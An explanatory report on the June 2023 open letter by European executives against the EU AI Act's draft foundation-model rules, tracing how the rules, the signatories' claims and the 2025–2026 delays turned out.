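# The June 2023 executives' letter against the EU AI Act, and how its predictions turned out

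## What the letter warned of, who signed it and how lawmakers answered

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 people, most of them heads of European companies, published an open letter against the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. They included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault and the three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Two weeks earlier the European Parliament had voted to add rules for the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The signatories warned that those rules could drive companies and capital out of Europe and create a productivity gap with the United States.

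### The AI Act and the Parliament's draft

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021. The EU published the final text in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act's original design regulates AI by what people use it for. A few uses are illegal. Strict rules apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in screening job applicants or as a safety part of a product. Their makers have to document them, keep logs and show that they conform to the law before selling them. A lighter rule for chatbots and deepfakes requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine or a fake. Most other uses are subject to few rules or none.

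That scheme fits a product with a known purpose better than a model that can both draft contracts and sort CVs. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, well after the Commission had made its proposal. *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) describes how lawmakers then scrambled to modernise the bill. The Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

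Members used the same vote to lengthen the list of banned uses. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists additions including live biometric identification in public places and the sorting of people by traits such as ethnicity or religion. The executives' letter objected to a new article, 28b, on what the Parliament called foundation models, and did not mention the added bans. *AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, summarises the draft's definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

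Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, the provider of such a model would have had to do the following before releasing it:

- find, reduce and document foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- design the model for adequate performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, as well as "corrigibility" (roughly, how easily people can correct it), and test all this extensively, for example with independent experts;
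- build in ways to measure energy use, and cut energy use and waste once technical standards for doing so existed;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the firms that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, train the model with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. All these duties applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

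None of it was law yet. The vote set the Parliament's position for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle a final text. Those talks began the same evening. Meyer cautioned at the time that national governments and lobbyists might well change the result.

### The warning

The French developers' site Developpez has a copy of the full letter, under the title *Artificial Intelligence*, with the list of names. The copy's central sentences match word for word those Fortune quoted on publication. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the newspapers Handelsblatt and Financial Times had the letter first.

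The argument runs as follows. Generative AI is a technology on the scale of the internet or the silicon chip, and countries with the strongest language models will gain a decisive advantage, in culture as well as in business, because these models will replace search engines and become everyday assistants. Europe therefore has to be among the builders. The Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", at a time when nobody knows much about the real risks or even the business model. From there the signatories went on to four predictions:

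1. Companies that develop or use such systems would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks".
2. Highly innovative companies could move their activities abroad.
3. Investors could withdraw their capital from European foundation models, and from European AI in general.
4. Europe would end up with "a critical productivity gap" to the United States.

The signatories wrote that costs and liability risks "would" follow, but only that the rules "could lead to" companies and capital leaving. They also used "would" for the productivity gap, but that gap is a result of the departures, so it can be no more certain than they are. The signatories gave no date for any of this, and no number of companies, sum of money or measure of productivity. All of their predictions depend on the rules being those in "the version recently adopted by the European Parliament".

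Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of the organisers, told Reuters that the letter was aimed mainly at the Parliament's version, because it had moved from regulating risk to regulating technology (Mukherjee, 2023). That is a fair description of Article 28b, whose duties did not depend on how the model was used. The signatories did not estimate the cost of these duties, which makes it hard to judge whether they were "disproportionate". They also did not explain which liability they had in mind. Perhaps they meant fines, since Article 28b contains no rule on damages.

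Outside experts disagreed about who would bear the burden of the rules. Georg Ringe, a professor of corporate law at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune that companies like Google had an "armada of lawyers", while start-ups would carry the burden and might think twice about doing anything in Europe. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI ethics, thought having no such rules was the greater danger to innovation, since developers and deployers would then have to do all the work of compliance. The draft supports Bennett's point to some extent, because Article 28b obliged the maker of a model to give downstream firms, such as a carmaker that buys its AI, the documentation they needed for their own compliance.

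The letter was also less hostile to regulation than some of the coverage suggested. Its signatories called the need for proper regulation "undeniable" and named three requirements that "must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before release. They opposed writing the regulation of generative AI into statute with a "rigid compliance logic". They wanted the law to set out only broad principles, which an expert EU body would put into practice through a process that could adapt quickly and that involved business. They also wanted a transatlantic framework that would create a "legally binding level playing field". *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, by Krempl and Hahn, took the signatories to mean that self-regulation by industry would be enough to meet the three requirements. The letter does not say this, and its request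 for legally binding rules is hard to reconcile with that reading.

### Who signed, and who organised it

The letter had 163 signatories, most of them from France and Germany. The best-known were the chief executives of Siemens, Renault, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, E.ON, Carrefour, Danone and Henkel, and the chairmen of Airbus and Safran. Dozens of start-up founders also signed, as did investors such as Niklas Zennström of the venture firm Atomico. So did the heads of business lobbies, including the French employers' federation MEDEF and the German AI Association. Some signatories were not executives, including Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne.

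Few of the signatories had any prospect of training a foundation model. The clearest exceptions were Mistral's founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist of the American company Meta. Nobody signed for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, although Aleph Alpha was lobbying on the same subject. The signatures are good evidence of how worried European business was, but weaker evidence of the cost of complying with Article 28b, because most signatories would never have had to comply with it.

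According to Mukherjee, O, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg (founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia) and René Obermann (chairman of Airbus) organised the letter. Two of the three had a financial interest in Mistral.

O appears on the list only as a former secretary of state. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records a French parliamentary hearing in May 2026 at which the committee's chairman introduced him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral since April 2023, through a consulting company, and as its public-affairs adviser until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, calls O the company's main lobbyist and puts the reported gain on the shares at €23 million. It also quotes him as saying in 2022, when he was a minister, "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American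 one. O told the hearing that his positions had not changed at all. That can be consistent with his 2022 remark if he had in mind rules on how AI is used, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, but his change of employer is hard to overlook.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania*, zu Fürstenberg's fund, La Famiglia, had just invested in Mistral's first funding round, which raised €105 million and closed in the same month as the letter. Zu Fürstenberg also used stronger language than the letter, speaking of "catastrophic implications for European competitiveness" in a news story reposted by the blog tecknowloggy (2023), though this too referred to the Act "in its current form". Neither Mukherjee nor Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Obermann had a stake in Mistral.

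Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin signed as founders of Alan, a French health insurer. They were also advisers to Mistral and major shareholders in it from the start, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). Counting them, the founders, O and zu Fürstenberg, at least seven signatories had a tie to Mistral. The list shows the tie for only three of them. These ties don't make the warning wrong. A company about to train large models knows more than most about what the rules would cost it, but it also has a strong reason to exaggerate that cost.

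### Tudorache's reply

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who was one of the two members leading the bill through the Parliament, responded the same day. He told Reuters that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and had reacted to the prompting of a few people with "a vested interest in this topic". He complained to the German news site heise, in the report by Krempl and Hahn, of an "aggressive lobby" that was hijacking serious companies. In AP's *Company executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023), he said the letter's only concrete suggestions were already in the bill: standards written in a process led by industry, a seat for industry in governance, and a light regime built on transparency.

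The remark about vested interests is well supported, given who organised the letter. The letter gives little support for the charge of careless reading, since its one factual claim about the draft, that the rules applied regardless of use, was correct. The claim that the draft already contained the proposals needs to be checked against the European Parliament's text.

| What the signatories asked for | What the draft of June 2023 offered | Match |
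|---|---|---|
| Only broad principles in the law | Specific duties in Article 28b, which providers were to meet in line with the state of the art | Mostly no |
| An expert body at EU level | An independent AI Office in Brussels to monitor, advise and coordinate | Partly |
| A process that adapts to new technology | Technical standards, guidance and supervised test environments, around fixed duties | Partly |
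| Dialogue with business | An advisory forum with quarterly consultations, and regular talks with model developers | Yes |
| A transatlantic framework | A task for the AI Office to help cooperation with non-EU countries | Barely |

Tudorache was right about standards. The draft extended the system of harmonised standards to foundation models. Under that system, authorities presume that a company complies if it follows an officially listed technical standard. The people writing those standards had to promote investment and innovation and balance the interests involved. However, the Commission could write specifications itself if the standards came late.

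Tudorache was also right about the seat at the table, but it came without a vote. Only the national supervisory authorities could vote on the management board of the AI Office proposed in the draft. (Today's AI Office is a different body and is part of the Commission.) The proposed Office could recommend changes and issue guidance, but it could not rewrite the duties, which is the power the signatories wanted an expert body to have.

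The draft's rules for foundation models were much heavier than the "light regulatory regime" Tudorache described. He told heise that the draft required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b also required risk mitigation, data governance, testing, quality management and safeguards against illegal content. The rules were still lighter than those for high-risk systems. The Parliament had not put foundation models in the high-risk class, a choice OpenAI had lobbied for, and Article 28b did not oblige providers to obtain an outside certificate before release.

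Both sides wanted models tested before release and some labelling of AI-generated content. They disagreed about whether to put the detailed obligations in the statute, where companies could be sure of them and only legislators could change them, or to leave them to a regulator that could revise them as the technology changed.

### What would settle it

The warning was borne out if the EU enacted the substance of Article 28b and companies, capital and productivity suffered as a result. It was refuted if the EU enacted those rules and the damage did not follow. If the negotiators dropped or diluted the rules, the warning was never tested.

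People's verdicts on the letter depend largely on how much of Article 28b they think survives in the final law's rules for general-purpose AI models, a later term for roughly what the letter called foundation models. They also depend on whether people count the delays of 2025 and 2026, which concern high-risk systems, in favour of a warning about foundation models. The choice of measure matters too. Europe already trailed the United States in AI in 2023, so a gap today proves little unless it has widened partly because of the law.

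The letter may also have helped to change the rules it criticized. Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the signatories, says lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive in the final negotiations. If so, the absence of the predicted exodus doesn't show whether the prediction was right or wrong, because the rules had changed.

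## Whether the rules the letter attacked became law

The rules the letter attacked did not become law for most models. The final AI Act has binding rules for all general-purpose AI models, but most developers only have to document their models, inform the firms that build on them and respect copyright. The Parliament wanted every developer to test its models and reduce their risks, but the final law requires this only of the makers of the most powerful models. The signatories had predicted what would happen if the Parliament's version became law. That condition was partly met for a handful of companies and mostly unmet for the rest.

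### From one set of rules to two tiers

The Parliament gave up its single set of rules a little over four months after voting for it. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a three-tier plan that Spain, which was chairing the Council, circulated in October 2023. All foundation models would have to meet some transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by the computing power used to train them, would have further duties, including tests by outside experts. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

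After the negotiators met on 24 October, a deal on tiered rules seemed within reach. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Parliament had abandoned its plan for uniform rules. The strictest duties would instead fall mainly on the leading AI companies, most of them outside Europe. The negotiators still had not defined a "high-impact" model, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

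European AI companies disliked this version too. The European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, argued in a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms that computing power is a poor guide to risk, that lawmakers would have to keep updating the threshold, and that companies could easily get round it. They accepted documentation and internal testing for all models, but wanted no further requirements for open models, and outside testing and audits for closed ones. Another group of European businesses went further in a joint letter to the negotiators, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*. They wanted rules only for systems in high-risk uses, and called external testing regardless of risk unworkable.

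The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept stricter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). In a joint paper that month, the three countries opposed both "un-tested norms" and the tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Germany, France and Italy, 2023). The only compulsory element was a model card, an information sheet for each model. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* adds that developers would have had to publish the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and that a European body would have written guidelines. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that companies would have faced no penalties at first.

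Bareis thought "mandatory self-regulation" close to a contradiction, since nobody would check whether companies kept their promises or punish them if they didn't. The more practical objection was that if the maker of a model has few obligations, the firms that build products on it have to deal with its faults, and they may be unable to. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* makes this argument but acknowledges that rules for high-impact models could also burden start-up challengers. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, pointed out that model makers can often dictate contract terms. It also reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a federation of smaller tech firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. This casts doubt on the June letter's prediction of disproportionate costs for companies that use these models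 as well as for those that develop them, because light rules for developers can mean more work for users.

The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The negotiators announced a deal on 9 December. France, Germany and Italy lost on the main principle, because the law has both binding duties and tiers. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they meet those duties, may have been some consolation.

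### The draft and the law compared

The final rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duties for all general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law, did not change those duties. The extra duties for models with "systemic risk" are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The table compares both sets of duties with the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

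| Point | Draft of June 2023 | Final law | Final duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All foundation models, with the same core duties | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Lighter for most |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for downstream firms, kept for ten years | Technical documentation for regulators on request, and information for downstream firms | About the same |
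| Copyright | For generative AI, a public summary of copyrighted training data | A public summary of all training content, and a policy for complying with copyright law | Heavier |
| Risk assessment and testing | Required for all models | Required only for models with systemic risk | Much lighter for most, similar for the largest |
| Checks of training data for bias | Required for all models | No separate duty, only documentation | Lighter |
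| Quality management and public registration | Required for all models | Neither, but developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | Lighter |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exempt from the documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk | Lighter |
| Computing threshold | None, though the proposed AI Office would have monitored "large training runs" | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | New, and it spares smaller models |
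| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Heavier |

The copyright duty is stricter because developers must also respect rights holders' decisions to opt out of data mining. Article 53 has no equivalent of the draft's duty to build in safeguards against illegal content.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its impact is equivalent. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.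 In a set of questions and answers on the law, the Commission estimated that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies make them. That number can grow as models get bigger, but the Commission can raise the threshold.

### What a developer like Mistral would have owed, and what it owes

A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Suppose that a company of Mistral's size trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens:

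6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ operations

The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ training operations as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, so this model qualifies. Its training compute is about one-eleventh of the threshold for systemic risk.

Under the draft, the company would have had to meet every duty in Article 28b before release. Under the law, its four main duties are to write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only the last two apply if the company releases the model under a suitable open-source licence and makes the weights and the required information public. This exemption matters to Mistral, which has released many of its models that way.

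Now suppose that the company trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. (Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, but Mistral has not published the amount of training data, so this is only an illustration.) The draft would have treated this model exactly like the smaller one. Under the law, the company has the same four duties and several more:

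- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

An open licence no longer removes any of the duties. For this model, the law is roughly as demanding as the draft. The company no longer has to set up a quality management system or separately check datasets for bias, but it must report incidents, which Article 28b did not require.

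The cost of all this is harder to determine. Stanford CRFM informally estimated the extra cost of 16 disclosures, most of them based on the Parliament's text, and rated it "minimal" for 13 and "some" for the other three. The estimate left out legal fees, which may be substantial for a small company. The list resembles what the law now requires below the threshold, so the estimate is some evidence that compliance there is affordable. It doesn't cover the draft's expensive parts, such as risk reduction and quality management. Stanford CRFM also did not estimate the cost of its proposed upper tier, though it expected this to be small compared with the cost of building a model in that tier. It asked developers who complained about costs to name the especially onerous items, which the June signatories had not done.

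### Liability

The "liability risks" in the letter could be fines or compensation for damage. If the signatories meant fines, the maximum went up. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum is higher under both texts, so a start-up's maximum fine rose from €10 million to €15 million. However, a start-up has far fewer duties to breach unless its model is above the threshold, and the Commission can fine it only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

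If they meant compensation for damage, the relevant rules were in two other proposals, which the Commission had made in September 2022, nine months before the letter. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The member states and the Parliament never agreed on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

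The EU did adopt the other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. A court can presume the defect and the causal link where the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal files. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

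Liability for AI is therefore increasing in Europe, as the signatories predicted, but mostly because of a law they did not mention. That law has not yet had time to drive anyone away. Moving abroad would also do little to help a company escape that law or the AI Act, because both apply to companies outside the EU that sell there.

### What the signatories got

The law partly meets the signatories' request for broad principles and an expert EU body. Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and leaves the method to the Code of Practice, and later to harmonised standards. The Commission can change the threshold and the list of required documents without a new law.

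The AI Office, which the Commission set up by a decision of January 2024, supervises all this. It is more powerful than the independent office in the Parliament's draft, which would mainly have monitored and advised. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish proposal from November 2023 to give the Commission sole power to enforce certain duties for foundation models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market, though it prefers to start with technical talks. The signatories deserve little credit for the existence of an AI Office, since the draft they criticised already included one.

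There is no transatlantic framework. The code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 is voluntary. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The signatories wanted safety testing of generative AI before release to be enforced. The law requires less than that for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Under Article 53, their developers must document the tests they have done, but they do not have to do any particular tests.

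### Whether the letter changed the law

The signatories may have helped to avert the harm they predicted. Tudorache believed instead that they had misread the draft, and that it was never as burdensome as they thought.

Tudorache described the draft as a matter of transparency alone. Copyright aside, that description fits the final rules for smaller models much better than it fits Article 28b. The law firm Fieldfisher also warned, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, that models such as GPT-3 would probably have to leave the market at once if the draft applied. That may well be too pessimistic, since developers would have had time to adapt, but Fieldfisher was describing the same burden as the signatories.

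The first reading has better support, though the evidence is circumstantial. The signatories mainly complained that the draft regulated all foundation models heavily, whatever their use, and the Parliament dropped uniform rules within four months. The French, German and Italian paper also resembles the letter. Cédric O had complained in June that the Parliament was regulating technology instead of risk, and the three governments argued in November that the law should regulate systems and their uses and leave the models to codes of conduct. But this argument was common in industry, and the governments could have heard it from many people.

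The letter proposed neither tiers nor a computing threshold. One signatory, the law professor Philipp Hacker, had his own plan for three layers of binding rules. Neither the European AI Forum nor the industry group mentioned the June letter in their appeals to the negotiators. Bareis and Taylor Wessing attribute the three governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies in the autumn, and Bareis names Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory also credits those two companies' lobbying in the final talks. But by 24 October, before the three governments blocked the deal, the Parliament had already conceded the point that mattered most to the signatories by giving up uniform rules. The later lobbying can explain why the rules became weaker still, but not why the Parliament made that concession.

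Industry pressure as a whole therefore probably made the law lighter, and the letter was an early and prominent part of it. There is no direct evidence that the letter by itself changed any article. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of other industry pressure, because Mistral's founders and O signed the letter and Mistral kept lobbying afterwards.

After the December deal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, predicted the same harm from the weaker law. It forecast "an exodus of European AI companies" (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*). Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum instead expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen Europe's start-ups. Both forecasts were about the law the EU passed, so later events can test them more directly than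 the letter's predictions.

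## Whether the delays of 2025 and 2026 prove the letter right

The delays do not prove the 2023 letter right, because the EU postponed different rules. It gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties replaced the ones the signatories had attacked and have applied since 2 August 2025. The delays do support a broader complaint that the Act was harder to comply with than lawmakers had expected.

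### The case that the EU came round

On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture firm General Catalyst, published their letter. The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for models were due to start a month later, and the Code of Practice that would explain them had not yet appeared. Dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, had made a similar appeal a few days earlier, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025).

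The Commission at first refused a delay. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until the supporting standards were ready, or until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

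Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made a complaint close to that of 2023 in his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He gave the Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold as an example of rules that hamper innovation. In a speech in September 2025, between the refusal and the proposal, he called the Act a source of uncertainty and asked for a pause, but only for the high-risk rules. By then most large developers had signed the Code of Practice, and he thought that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had made their responsibilities clearer.

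The Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its notice of the vote. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council followed on 29 June. (The Parliament's research service mistakenly gives the date of adoption as 29 May.) The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, just before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

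The best evidence for the signatories is in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which give the reasons for the law. Lawmakers write there that the late arrival of standards and national authorities had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The signatories had predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" three years earlier.

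Besides changing dates, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified the paperwork for mid-sized companies and took machinery out of most of the Act. The last change helps machine builders such as Voith and Herrenknecht, whose heads signed the letter in 2023. The relief is partial because the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

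### Who signed both letters

Twenty people signed both letters, about an eighth of the 163 signatories of 2023 and a third of the 58 names now on the 2025 list. That list had 50 names when RCR Wireless printed it in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

| Group | Signed in both 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Start-ups and younger tech companies | Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve (Alan), Tarik Benabdallah (Pelico), Thomas Clozel (Owkin), Philippe Corrot (Mirakl), Daniel Krauss (Flix), Bastian Nominacher (Celonis), Hanno Renner (Personio), Matthieu Rouif (Photoroom) |
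| Established companies | Alexandre Bompard (Carrefour), Christian Bruch (Siemens Energy), Bernard Charlès (Dassault Systèmes), Ralph Dommermuth (United Internet), Harold Goddijn (TomTom), Maurice Lévy (Publicis), Clemens Maier (Ravensburger), Michael Pieper (Artemis) |
| Investors and associations | Jeannette zu Fürstenberg (La Famiglia, later EU AI Champions), Daniel Abbou (German AI Association, later European AI Forum), Verena Pausder (the Delius family business, later German Startup Association) |

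Airbus's chairman, René Obermann, signed the 2023 letter, and its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, signed the 2025 one. Nobody signed the second letter for Siemens, Renault, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, E.ON, Danone, Henkel or Safran. The newcomers included ASML, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Axa and TotalEnergies, as well as Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, two start-ups that train their own image and voice models.

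Zu Fürstenberg helped to organise the first letter and signed the second for the coalition behind it, so the two are not independent evidence. The letters also make different claims. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the German version of the first letter, is firmer than the English version, calling it highly likely that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital. The 2025 signatories wrote that complex rules put at risk the growth of European champions and the ability of industry to use AI on a large scale, but they did not predict that companies would leave or investors would withdraw.

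### What individual signatories said and did later

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, did not sign the second letter because he thought a pause too weak. He wanted lawmakers to rewrite the law during the two-year pause, not apply it unchanged afterwards, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. In the same interview, in July 2025, he called the AI Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind", as quoted in Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). He was even harsher about the Data Act, a separate EU law on access to industrial data, calling it "toxic" for digital business models.

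The Omnibus did not satisfy Busch. In August 2026 he said that a law like the AI Act takes perhaps two years to pass, and that AI models may advance six or eight times in that period, according to trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). The AI Act took more than three years, which strengthens his point. He warned about European regulation again in November, in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), though he also called industrial AI a once-in-a-century opportunity for Germany and Europe. His opposition has grown stronger, but it has shifted from the regulation of foundation models to European tech rules in general.

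Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, sounded much milder, although its founder Philippe Corrot signed both letters. Its head of corporate affairs, Hugo Weber, told Sifted that the company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". His main complaints were that nobody could say how much a company may modify an AI system before it takes on the legal duties of a provider, and that regulators in the 27 member states read the Act differently. He also worried that American companies might withhold their models from Europe, which would hurt the firms that build on them.

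Mensch was the only one of Mistral's three founders to sign in 2025. Yann LeCun and Philipp Hacker also did not sign that year. LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, which is consistent with his signature that June. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, an AI company based in Paris. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had also signed in 2023, as head of the medical AI start-up Nabla. Hacker had himself proposed binding rules for foundation models, so the fact that he did not join a campaign for a pause does not necessarily mean he changed his mind.

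### What the EU postponed and what it kept

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaching those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
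| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In 2025, the executives wanted a two-year delay. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for regulated products and nothing for general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

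In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged and amends only one paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give such a code general legal force and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Elsewhere, the Omnibus lets developers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. The short delay to the content-marking requirement also helps makers of generative AI, but labelling was one of the few requirements the 2023 signatories had supported.

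Supervision became stricter in one respect. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would normally include Mistral's chatbot. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties. This arrangement is closer to the single expert body that the signatories wanted, and such companies avoid dealing with 27 different regulators. The change does little for a company like Mirakl when it builds on other firms' models, because national authorities still supervise those products.

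A defender of the letter could reply that the signatories had criticised the whole draft, which they said would endanger Europe's competitiveness, "especially" in generative AI. But all four predictions follow from the passage on foundation models. The signatories also asked lawmakers to take a "risk-based approach", and the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that most clearly takes one. The delay suggests that this approach was also expensive to put into practice, which the signatories had not predicted.

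### Why the high-risk rules were late

*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for harmonised standards on high-risk systems, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

The late standards are awkward for both sides of the 2023 argument. Dragoș Tudorache, who had cited industry-led standards in his reply to the letter, was too optimistic about how well they would work. The signatories had wanted to settle the details outside the statute, together with business, and standard-setting was the part of the system that most resembled that proposal.

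In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), sent to the Commission on 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and was now using them as a reason for a pause. This is plausible, because companies supply many of the people who write standards. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the Commission requested the standards more than a year before the EU published the final law, so the drafters had to start without a settled text.

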